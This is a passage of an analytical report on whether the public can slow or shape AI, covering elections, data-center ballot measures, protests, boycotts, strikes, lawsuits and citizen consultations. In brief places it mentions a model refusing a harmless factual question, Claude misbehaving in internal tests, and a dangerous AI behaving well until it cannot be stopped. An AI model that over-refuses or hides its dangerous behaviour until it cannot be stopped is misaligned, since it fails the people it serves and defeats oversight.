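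Trump called the accord "morally binding," but companies face no legal penalty for ignoring it. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that companies could decide for themselves what counted as safety, according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). The accord leaves open the possibility of later laws, but on the day of the signing House Speaker Mike Johnson promised no legislation. If opinion on AI works like a thermostat, even a voluntary accord may have reduced the demand for a law.

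The midterms will change congressional committees first. The majority party chooses the committee chairs, who decide which bills get a hearing and can force executives to testify. None of this requires Trump's consent. The National Law Review (2026) predicts hearings on safety incidents and model testing early in 2027. House Democrats who lead their party on the relevant committees have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Companies could refuse that request in 2026, but the same Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas in January 2027.

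The new Congress will have several AI proposals to consider. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is likely to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, has published a framework that includes enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. The CLAIM Act, a draft from Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm through conduct that would be illegal for a person. Two other bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, have supporters in both parties. None of the four had become law by early December 2026.

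Overriding a presidential veto requires two-thirds of both houses, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Trump, who has opposed binding safety rules and remains in office until January 2029, can therefore block a bill with the support of only 34 senators. Democrats also disagree about what they want, with proposals ranging from technical standards to federal charters for AI companies, like those for banks. Some Democrats won with help from Leading the Future.

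Congress could still pass AI rules by attaching them to a bill the president can't easily veto, such as the annual defense budget. Republicans might also reconsider after such a heavy defeat, since 66 percent of registered voters in an October survey wanted more AI regulation. But the National Law Review rates measures on children's online safety and chip exports as the most likely to pass. Congress could pass both without restricting which models developers train and release.

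Blocking a law remains easier than passing one. According to the same analysis, the new Congress is far less likely to override state AI laws, because Democrats generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed. The midterms therefore did more to protect the laws of California, New York and other states than to secure a new federal law.

### A law without an electoral fight

The European Union passed a broad AI law without anything like the American campaign. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. The European Parliament approved it by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, and ministers from the member states approved it in May. Voters had elected that Parliament in 2019, when AI was hardly an election issue, and the next election came three months after Parliament's vote on the Act.

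Officials and legislators could do this partly because the EU's institutions differ from those of the US. The Commission's job is to propose laws, so the Act didn't depend on a party making it a priority, and no president could veto it. Member governments could have blocked it. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the most general models, but they accepted a compromise. The Act now applies to American companies' models too, and the Commission can fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

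Binding rules on AI evidently do not require an electoral fight. Officials did not necessarily ignore the public without one, since Lundgren and Tallberg judged the EU's approach closer to what people want than the American one. But if voters did little to press for a law, few of them may defend it when companies ask for changes. In July 2025 a group of chief executives, including those of Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, urged the Commission to pause the Act for two years. A Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause, Transformer reported. That November, with no European election in between, the Commission proposed delaying many of the rules for high-risk uses of AI.

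## Can local opposition, protest, boycotts, strikes or lawsuits slow AI?

People who want to slow AI can ask a town council to refuse a building permit, protest at a company's office, cancel a subscription, go on strike or sue, all without waiting for a legislature. They have had the most success so far against data centers, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. A company can write software almost anywhere, but a data center needs land, a lot of electricity and usually a local permit, so its neighbors have some power over it.

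### The votes of November 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centers, and the industry won only one. Reported totals differ because they count different things. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists 41 measures that day, 40 of them decided in favor of limits. The research firm Redbud Consulting counted 44 out of 45, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), perhaps because it used a broader definition. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a count of 46 out of 47 from the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, which covered the whole year up to November 4. Monterey Park, California, for example, voted 86 percent to 14 in June to ban data centers, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026).

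Many of these measures are much milder than a ban. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) exaggerates in describing all the successful ones as banning construction or halting every planned facility. Some last only 180 days. Others apply only to sites that draw more than about 25 megawatts, which exempts ordinary data centers but covers the huge campuses that companies want for AI. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) found at least six places that voted for an outright ban. One of the strictest measures, in Kansas, bars for ten years any facility that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

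The results are also less national than they look, since 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio (Cato Institute, 2026). But more than half of all the measures began with citizens collecting signatures, and the campaigns seem to have won with very little money. Data Center Resistance, an activist group, says the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in making the gap look large, but the campaigns' results would be impressive even if the real gap were far smaller.

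The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people, where about three-quarters of voters rejected the measure after the mayor and the chamber of commerce urged them to. Construction of a large data center had begun there less than a month after residents learned of it, and by the time of the vote they could no longer expect to get rid of it by voting. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that a stricter rule might have led the developer to move its site outside the town's boundaries, which would have put the tax revenue at risk.

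### How much construction has opposition stopped?

Several research groups track projects that run into local opposition. The table combines figures from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) and Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

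| Tracker | Months of 2026 | Outcome | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April to June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July to September | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | July to September | Canceled | Not given | $130 billion |

The rows can't be added together to get a total for the year, because a project that residents delayed in February may be one that its developer canceled in August. The last two rows cover the same months and the same outcome, but Heatmap's figure is twice Relae's. Heatmap thinks even its figure is too low, because only about 60 percent of projects disclose what they would cost.

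Announced values can also make the damage look much greater than it is. Companies have announced 300 gigawatts of new US capacity for 2027 to 2030, but Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts that they will build only 121. Many of the projects that opponents defeated might therefore have failed anyway, for lack of a customer or a power line. Still, Relae's count of cancellations rose from seven in the third quarter of 2025 to 16 in the same quarter of 2026. Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 by refusing permission or banning the use of the land, and developers withdrew the other five.

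Temporary local bans on data centers, called moratoria, are numerous but have delayed little construction. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked more than 300 of them against the records of individual projects. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) reports that they were likely to delay 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, while companies expected to open 38 gigawatts in 2027. A moratorium usually stops officials from accepting new applications, so it doesn't affect projects that already have permits. It may also expire before a later project needs a permit. Michigan had 45 moratoria but almost no projects for them to stop. In Brownsville, Texas, the city's moratorium didn't apply to a planned SpaceX data center because the city had removed the site from its limits.

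State governments can do more. In July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul imposed the first statewide pause, suspending environmental permits for very large data centers for up to a year. But New York had only 205 megawatts of such capacity in operation, compared with more than 17,000 in Virginia, according to *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses* (Getlen, 2026). Texas matters far more, and its environmental regulator stopped issuing permits in September. The regulator resumed its reviews on November 17, but the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new pause from January. Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, told CBS News that she plans to order one too (*Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*).

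Goldman Sachs estimated that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of the planned expansion in US data center capacity, according to CoinGape's *Goldman Sachs Warns Democratic Wins Could Threaten 45% of US Data Center*. "Affect" could mean anything from a few weeks' delay to cancellation. If every project in that 45 percent slipped by six months, the average delay across the whole expansion would be 2.7 months (0.45 × 6). The bank expects any moratoria to be short-lived, according to newmoney's *Goldman Sachs*. In November it still thought companies could add 52 gigawatts in 2028, as Reuters' *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power and gas demand* reported.

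Rystad Energy's estimate is much lower, with only 16 percent of the planned capacity it expects companies to build still needing approval. The 45 percent figure probably includes projects that already have their permits but are in states where a governor might declare a pause. If Texas stops issuing permits until September 2027, Rystad expects about 3 gigawatts to be delayed. Another year of pauses would raise that to more than 10 and leave the country with about 170 gigawatts at the end of 2029 instead of 177. Slow construction already causes longer delays.

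Data center projects due in 2028 are the most at risk. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, calculate that in the 20 largest state markets, builders had started on about three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 but had not broken ground on most of the capacity due in 2028. A long moratorium in Texas could therefore do far more damage than local moratoria have so far.

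### Where the projects go instead

Some developers that lose in one place will build in another. Doan, Ford and Eckhouse report in *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval* that Gordon Johnson of GLJ Research told clients that Texas projects with neither power nor permits would "probably go to Louisiana, Oklahoma or nowhere." Others may leave the country. The Cato Institute, which favors free markets and opposes a national ban, mentions a $15 billion expansion by Google in Malaysia. If a data center moves from a Texas town to Louisiana, the town's residents have won completely, but the move does almost nothing for people who fear superintelligence.

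Higher costs may last longer than the moratoria. From January 2027, Virginia will require large new users of the grid to commit for 14 years and put up collateral of as much as $1.5 million per megawatt. A developer planning a one-gigawatt campus could need $1.5 billion in collateral before installing any computers. Google can afford that more easily than a new company can. National Law Review notes that restrictions on building also raise the value of data centers that already have permits and power. Some of these belong to the companies that campaigners most want to stop.

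### Would less computing power slow AI?

Even if opponents cut the supply of computing power, developers could partly compensate by using it more efficiently. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so training a model with the same abilities a year later would take about a sixth as much computation.

If opposition halved the computing power available for training, efficiency would have to double before a developer could train the model it would otherwise have trained today. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, that would take 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 6, or about 4.6 months.

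The same method gives a delay of about eight days for Rystad's longer pause, which would lower US capacity at the end of 2029 by 4 percent.

These calculations depend on three assumptions. The first is that doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling computing power. The second is that training loses the same share of computing power as everything else, although a developer could protect its training by serving fewer customers. The third is that the cut happens once and computing power then grows as before. If opposition slowed that growth year after year, the delay would keep increasing.

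The most doubtful assumption is that efficiency would keep improving just as fast. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need computing power too. If halving computing power also slowed efficiency gains from sixfold to threefold a year, today's model would arrive 7.6 months late instead of 4.6. With computing power otherwise held constant, a model due in a year would arrive about 15 months late, and later models would fall further behind. The effect of a shortage therefore depends heavily on how much computing power this research needs.

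In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the dominant source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Yet Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A shortage of computing power might therefore hinder the search for new methods more than it hinders the training of any one model.

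Training such a model on Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, would take roughly 97,000 megawatt-hours of electricity, which a 25-megawatt data center would use in a little over five months. This estimate assumes that training takes 10²⁶ operations and that each chip runs at 40 percent of its top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling. Even a site small enough to escape many of the new local limits could finish the training run, though the experiments that come before it would need more.

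Local opposition could still slow AI by reducing the money developers have for new models. A developer with fewer data centers can serve fewer customers, so it earns less and may find it harder to raise funds. Fights over data centers also leave behind groups that know how to fill a hearing and collect signatures. Data Center Watch found that the number of active opposition groups more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026, and that they had spread to 49 states. But most of their members came together over electricity bills, water or noise, and a developer that pays for its own power plant may satisfy them without changing its models.

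### Protests at the companies' doors

Protests against AI itself have been much smaller. In June 2025 about 60 people gathered with the campaign group PauseAI outside Google DeepMind's London office to demand that the company keep its promises about publishing safety tests. A march past AI companies' offices in London in February 2026 drew a few hundred people. The Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco the next month was no larger. Its organizers asked each company to commit to a pause if its rivals did the same.

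Few people join AI safety protests, which Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, attributes to people who understand AI safety tending not to like protesting. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes her and describes how some activists tried to make up for small numbers with persistence. In 2025 a handful of people went on hunger strike in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India. Michael Trazzi spent a week without food outside Google DeepMind in London because he thought a company could easily ignore a one-day protest. He wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other major developers did too.

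In January 2026 an interviewer at Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it, and he said he thought so. This is close to what Trazzi had asked for, but there is no good evidence that the hunger strike caused it. The answer was also easy to give, because DeepMind would not have to act on it unless everyone else joined a pause, which is very unlikely without a treaty.

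A peaceful march has to influence a company through other people, such as employees, reporters or legislators. That can happen even when the public dislikes the protesters. The British group Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand better home insulation, and most people disapproved. Social Change Lab credits the group with raising the profile of insulation, after which more moderate organizations won policy changes. Insulate Britain had a concrete demand that a government could meet by spending money. Campaigners against AI don't yet agree on a demand, because Hollywood writers, neighbors of a data center and researchers who fear extinction want different things.

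PauseAI US welcomes anyone who supports a pause, whatever their reason. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI safety, thinks such an alliance would fill up with passionate people who misunderstand the problem, and cites arguments over data centers' water use as an example. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab replies that experts underestimate how well ordinary people can grasp a complicated subject. Rogers's view seems more useful for a protest that only has to draw a large crowd, because people can support a simple demand without agreeing on the reasons. Nguyen's worry becomes more serious once the protesters start choosing the demands.

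### Boycotts and the competitor next door

A boycott costs a company money directly, and one in early 2026 was large enough to show up in app data. The QuitGPT campaign asked people to cancel ChatGPT, at first mainly because OpenAI's president had made political donations. It grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon just after Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on February 28 as on the day before.

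That was a sharp rise from a low level. The organizers said in early March that more than 1.5 million people had taken part, including some who had only signed up or shared a message. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time, so it would have lost one user in 600 even if all 1.5 million had quit. If all of them had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost $30 million a month, or roughly 3 percent of its average monthly revenue in 2025. The real loss was probably smaller, because most users pay nothing.

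Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy," and the company added wording against the domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI's own employees and many commentators had also objected, so the boycott was only partly responsible.

Many of the people who left ChatGPT kept using AI. Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store that weekend. A boycott of one developer can punish a particular decision, and it works better when customers can switch to a competitor. But it does little to slow the industry, because the money they move from one frontier developer to another can pay for the second developer's next model. To slow AI as a whole, people would have to give up all the competing products at once, including those their employers buy for them.

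### What the Hollywood writers won

Strikers have won some of the clearest limits on how companies use AI. About 11,500 film and television writers began a 148-day strike on May 2, 2023. Pay was the larger issue, but they also feared that studios would have a chatbot draft a script and then hire a writer cheaply to fix it.

The contract that ended the strike let studios keep using AI, but it protected writers' credit and pay. AI-generated text doesn't count as literary material under the contract, so a studio can't use it to reduce a writer's fee. Studios must tell writers when any text they give them is AI-generated, and they can't force writers to use AI. Actors struck from July to November of the same year and won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of themselves.

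The writers had power because studios couldn't make most scripted shows without them. But the contract did not protect their jobs from other causes of job loss. By the union's count, television writing jobs fell by 42 percent in the 2023–24 season, mostly because studios were ordering fewer shows and the strike had stopped work.

The strike also put no pressure on the companies that build AI, whose customers include the studios. The union and the studios left open whether anyone could use existing scripts to train models, and in December 2024 the union was still urging the studios to sue over it. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, but they were defending their own copyrights.

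Frontier AI researchers are the workers who could most directly stop frontier research. They are few, hard to replace and well paid, and OpenAI's staff showed some influence when their outcry led Greg Brockman to drop his donation. But many researchers chose this work because they believe in it, and those who walk out can expect offers from competitors.

### Could job losses unite workers behind a ban?

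The philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred argue in *Automation and its Discontents* (2025) that rapid automation could turn workers around the world against AI and create enough pressure for an enforceable international ban on frontier research.

Sterri and Skjelbred are responding to Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who suggested that people worried about extinction should use AI accidents to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that the right kind of accident will happen. Companies could dismiss a small one as a fixable fault, a very large one might come too late, and a dangerous system might behave well until nobody could stop it. They argue that mass unemployment would be harder to dismiss. It would also give unions, small businesses and even employers' organizations a reason to act, and unions have members and international links that AI safety groups lack.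 Workers would demand a freeze on AI to save their jobs, which would also protect everyone from extinction.

The argument depends on how quickly jobs disappear. If the losses are gradual, new jobs appear, governments can placate people with small concessions, and those who lose their jobs may blame themselves for not learning new skills. Participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups similarly thought it was up to them to retrain.

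Sterri and Skjelbred conclude from this that, in the short run, people who want a ban might have to support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income. They call this ethically dubious, but less so than allowing accidents, because society generally accepts that firms may replace workers with machines.

That defense is weak. A firm that buys a machine wants to produce goods more cheaply, and would be just as pleased if every worker it dismissed found a better job the next day. An activist following this strategy needs the workers to suffer, because their anger is what produces the ban. Even if it is acceptable to cause a harm as a side effect of something useful, it doesn't follow that causing it on purpose is acceptable. The plan would also fail if people found out about it, since few unions would join a campaign whose allies had tried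 to put their members out of work. Sterri and Skjelbred recognize this danger and suggest that some activists could speed up automation while others organized the backlash, but they leave open whether anyone could keep such an arrangement secret.

The rest of their argument doesn't require anyone to make things worse, since automation may come quickly anyway. But angry workers may not ask for a ban on research. The Hollywood writers wanted control over how their employers used AI, and a law limiting the use of AI in accounting can give an accountant who fears for her job what she needs. Sterri and Skjelbred concede that a ban on use would probably not stop research, and that investors could pay for more powerful systems while waiting for the ban to end. For their plan to work, somebody would have to persuade the accountant that only a ban on research will protect her in the long run.

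Dangerous systems might also arrive before mass unemployment does. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that AI companies have to show investors a profit at each stage, so widespread automation should come first. But AI companies can earn a lot from tools that make employees faster without replacing them. A developer can also use its best models for its own research, which might make them much more capable without putting anyone outside the company out of work.

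An international ban would also need the participation of China, which bans independent unions and can suppress strikes. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that mass unemployment could help authoritarian leaders in other countries too, and make cooperation between governments harder. Workers whom AI has already replaced can't threaten to strike.

The argument is more convincing as an explanation of how a large coalition could form. Opponents of data centers have already shown that people can block the same project for unrelated reasons. Rapid job losses could well produce a larger and angrier movement than fear of extinction has, but its first demands would probably be about jobs.

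### Lawsuits need no majority

One person with a good legal claim can force a company to answer in court, whatever the rest of the public thinks. Lawsuits are therefore useful to people whose cause is unpopular or who can't wait for the next election. In Independence, Missouri, opponents of a proposed data center sued to get a referendum on its tax incentives after the city refused to allow one. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* records that a judge ruled against them in March. Developers can go to court too, and state law often protects the permits they already hold.

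Lawsuits have changed AI products when the plaintiffs could point to a particular victim and a practical remedy. In November 2025, the chatbot company Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters, after families sued it over the deaths of teenagers and other harm to children. Lawmakers and regulators were also pressing the company. Authors whose books Anthropic had copied from pirate libraries won a $1.5 billion settlement that year, or about $3,000 a book. But the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal, so the company could keep training on books it bought.

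On November 12, 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a much more ambitious lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

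California's unfair competition law suits this purpose in some ways, because it covers practices that are "unfair" as well as those that break another law, and it lets a judge order a company to stop. But private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice. The state's supreme court decided in 2023 that an organization can sometimes meet this test by showing that it had to spend its own resources countering the practice.

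The nonprofits will find it harder to show that building a model is unfair before it causes the catastrophe they fear. The executives' warnings prove that the companies knew of a risk, but the executives also say they are managing it. A judge who agreed with the nonprofits would have to define which models the companies may not develop and check that they comply, which many judges would consider a job for a legislature.

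The case could still matter if the nonprofits lose. If it survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed, the nonprofits can request internal documents and question executives under oath, and Congress or other plaintiffs might use what they learn. If the nonprofits win, the companies will almost certainly appeal, which could take years. An order would also bind only the companies named in the suit, so developers in China and any new American competitor could continue.

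## Can citizens shape AI by being consulted directly?

Governments and AI companies sometimes ask people directly what they want. In an open call for comment, a government invites anyone to send in their views. In a citizens' assembly, residents chosen by lot study a question, discuss it and make recommendations. A deliberative poll is similar, but the organizers survey people before and after the discussion instead of asking them to agree on recommendations. AI companies have run their own projects to find out how the public wants models to behave. The results of these consultations are usually only advice, unlike many of the local votes on data centers, which were binding.

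### Who answers an open call?

Very few people respond to open consultations. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares consultations on AI in three countries.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Powerful models that anyone can download | A national plan for ethical AI | Safe and responsible AI |
| Open for | Five weeks in 2024 | Nine days in 2024 | Two months in 2023 |
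| Responses | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Residents per response | About 1,000,000 | About 700,000 | About 50,000 |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) | Individuals (36%) |

American officials announced their consultation in speeches at Washington think tanks and in the government's official journal. They gave the public some background and 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions, which confused some respondents. Colombia's science ministry released its draft plan two days before its consultation began but didn't attach it to the announcement, and one respondent complained that the plan was hard to find.

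Australia made more effort, holding 11 roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants as well as publishing a discussion paper. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the Robodebt scandal may also have raised interest. During the consultation, an official inquiry reported on the automated scheme, which had unlawfully demanded money from people on welfare.

There is little evidence that the comments changed policy. Colombia published its final plan six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure and content as the draft. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had incorporated relevant contributions, but the plan didn't identify any. The American report didn't explain how comments had influenced it either. It advised against restricting downloadable models for now, which suited the many anonymous commenters who favored open models, but officials might have given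 the same advice without them.

Australia published a response that linked public suggestions to its plans, including a temporary expert group to advise on "guardrails" for AI. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments really changed policy because of the comments. That conclusion may be slightly harsh on Australia, but the expert group stopped work in September 2024, and in December 2025 the government abandoned its plan for mandatory guardrails.

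The small number of responses wouldn't matter much if officials only wanted information. One engineer who notices that a draft rule would accidentally ban a hospital's software can be more useful than 10,000 people who ask the government to be careful. American agencies must consider the comments they receive before issuing a binding rule, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored an important objection. But this consultation was for a report, so that duty didn't apply.

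Open calls are a very poor guide to what the public wants, though. Jillian Youngblood, who runs the nonprofit Civic Genius, made a similar complaint about public hearings in The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). She said hearings attract "professional citizens" and people who are angry about something, and leave out those who can't spare four hours for a meeting.

### What people chosen by lot think after discussion

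In March 2024, Taiwan held a deliberative poll on how large online platforms should use AI to deal with false information. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, wanted a response to scammers' deepfake advertisements that didn't rely on top-down censorship. The Ministry of Digital Affairs sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and got 1,760 usable replies, according to its *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*. It then selected people to match the population by age, gender and region, and recruited some extra participants from the digital industry.

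The 447 participants met online for an afternoon in groups of about ten. They had a handbook, reviewed by outside experts, with arguments for and against each proposal. They also watched two short videos and questioned eight specialists.

The discussion made people more cautious about some rules. Support for making platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyze content fell from 83 to 56 percent, and support for suspending AI systems that broke information standards fell from 90 to 84 percent. People's views of AI itself also became more mixed. The share who saw a positive effect on daily life rose from 67 to 77 percent, and the share who saw a negative effect rose from 16 to 35 percent.

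These changes suggest that participants took the arguments seriously, but the group was far from typical. Fewer than one in a hundred people who got the text message sent a usable reply. About 88 percent of participants had been to college, and 93 percent needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with the ministry's target of 54 percent. Participants' scores on a knowledge quiz rose by only half a question. The ministry compared participants' answers only with their own earlier ones, so some of the changes could have come from taking the same survey twice.

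The poll may have strengthened the case for the advertising rules in a new anti-fraud law, but it didn't start the process. The ministry said the results matched a government bill requiring advertising platforms to keep out fraud and label deepfakes. The law took its final form that July and makes platforms verify their advertisers and remove fraudulent content on request, according to Taipei Times (2025). But Taipei Times (2024) reported that the interior ministry was already drafting an anti-fraud law the day before the poll.

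In April, the ministry also talked to international technology companies about the public's concerns. The companies responded positively to the idea of submitting their models to Taiwan's AI evaluation center, but the ministry reported no binding commitment.

An assembly in Washington State had a narrower subject and a clearer route to decision-makers. In 2025 the Snohomish County Council voted 3 to 1 to hold an assembly on the county's own use of AI. In the spring of 2026, 29 residents each received $500 to spend three weekends hearing evidence and debating. They included a social worker, a retired engineer and a police officer in training. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that they agreed on 35 recommendations, on topics including privacy, transparency and human oversight. Councilmembers promised to consider making the recommendations law, but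 didn't promise to adopt any.

Assemblies on AI are becoming more common. In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals, set out in the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). California planned a larger exercise on the economic effects of AI, with an open survey in May 2026 and video discussions among a random sample in June. In the Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* (2026), people involved in the California program say its earlier consultation of wildfire survivors is already influencing how the state and local governments rebuild.

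### How Anthropic turned votes into training principles

In 2023 Anthropic trained a model on principles that members of the public had proposed and voted on. The experiment used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a written list of principles called a constitution. In one part of the training, a model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and these choices become training data.

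Anthropic's own staff had written the principles for its Claude models. For the experiment, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they got from votes to a trained model:

1. They recruited 1,002 US adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.
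2. They showed people short statements about how a chatbot should behave, starting with 21 examples of their own. People could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add statements for others to vote on. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.
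4. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the estimated share of the first group that agreed by the share of the second group that agreed.
5. They kept the statements with the highest scores until they had 95 separate ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to get in.
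6. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."
7. They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

The fourth step made it harder for the larger group (708 people) to outvote the smaller one (386 people). Suppose 98 percent of the larger group and 50 percent of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 81 percent of all participants then support it, but it scores only 0.49 (0.98 × 0.50) and fails. A statement that 86 percent of each group supports scores 0.74 and gets in.

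*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) finds the experiment promising but objects that it involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, because a minority too small or too scattered to form its own group can still lose every vote.

The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and it described good behavior more often than bad behavior to avoid.

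The differences between the two models were modest. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics, and people who tried both found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public's model was more willing to answer controversial factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused.

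This is good evidence that public input can change a model without making it less capable, but weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how well either model followed its principles. They also didn't ask people what the model should do when two principles conflict, for example when the most honest answer isn't the kindest. Participants got instructions and a page of common questions but didn't hear from experts or talk to one another.

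Anthropic kept its own constitution rather than adopting the public's. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the research, about respecting disability rights.

### What the companies have done since

OpenAI also began with an experiment, offering ten grants of $100,000 each in 2023 to teams that would test ways for the public to help decide how AI behaves. It then set up a team to continue this work.

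The team's largest published exercise, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025), compared the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries with the Model Spec, the document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Without reading the document, participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt OpenAI had chosen and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its ranking about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

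Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's staff adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They didn't show participants the final proposals, so participants couldn't correct any misunderstandings. OpenAI also said it was less likely to accept changes to the Model Spec's highest-ranking rules. In March 2026, it said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was still investing in this kind of public feedback.

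Anthropic has relied more on people it selects for their knowledge. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) replaced the old list of principles with a long explanation of how Claude should behave. It lists several Claude models among its authors and acknowledges outside reviewers, but the public did not vote on the text. Later in 2026, Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* described meetings with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups.

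A discussion at one of the meetings about how mentors help people keep to their values led Anthropic researchers to test a tool that reminded Claude of its ethical commitments during a task. Claude misbehaved much less in several internal tests when it had the tool. But a theologian at an invited meeting doesn't represent the public, and Anthropic says only that it hopes such conversations "might inform" the constitution and other work on Claude.

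Several other companies have paid more attention to what ordinary people think after learning about a subject. In November 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part in a deliberative poll about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people in the United States and India questioned experts and used briefing materials that academics and nonprofits had checked. Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of using them for medical or financial decisions. They were more open to the riskier uses if an agent had to ask for approval before completing an action.

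Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* presents these results as guidance, with no commitment to follow them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google weren't among the six companies.

### Who chooses the question?

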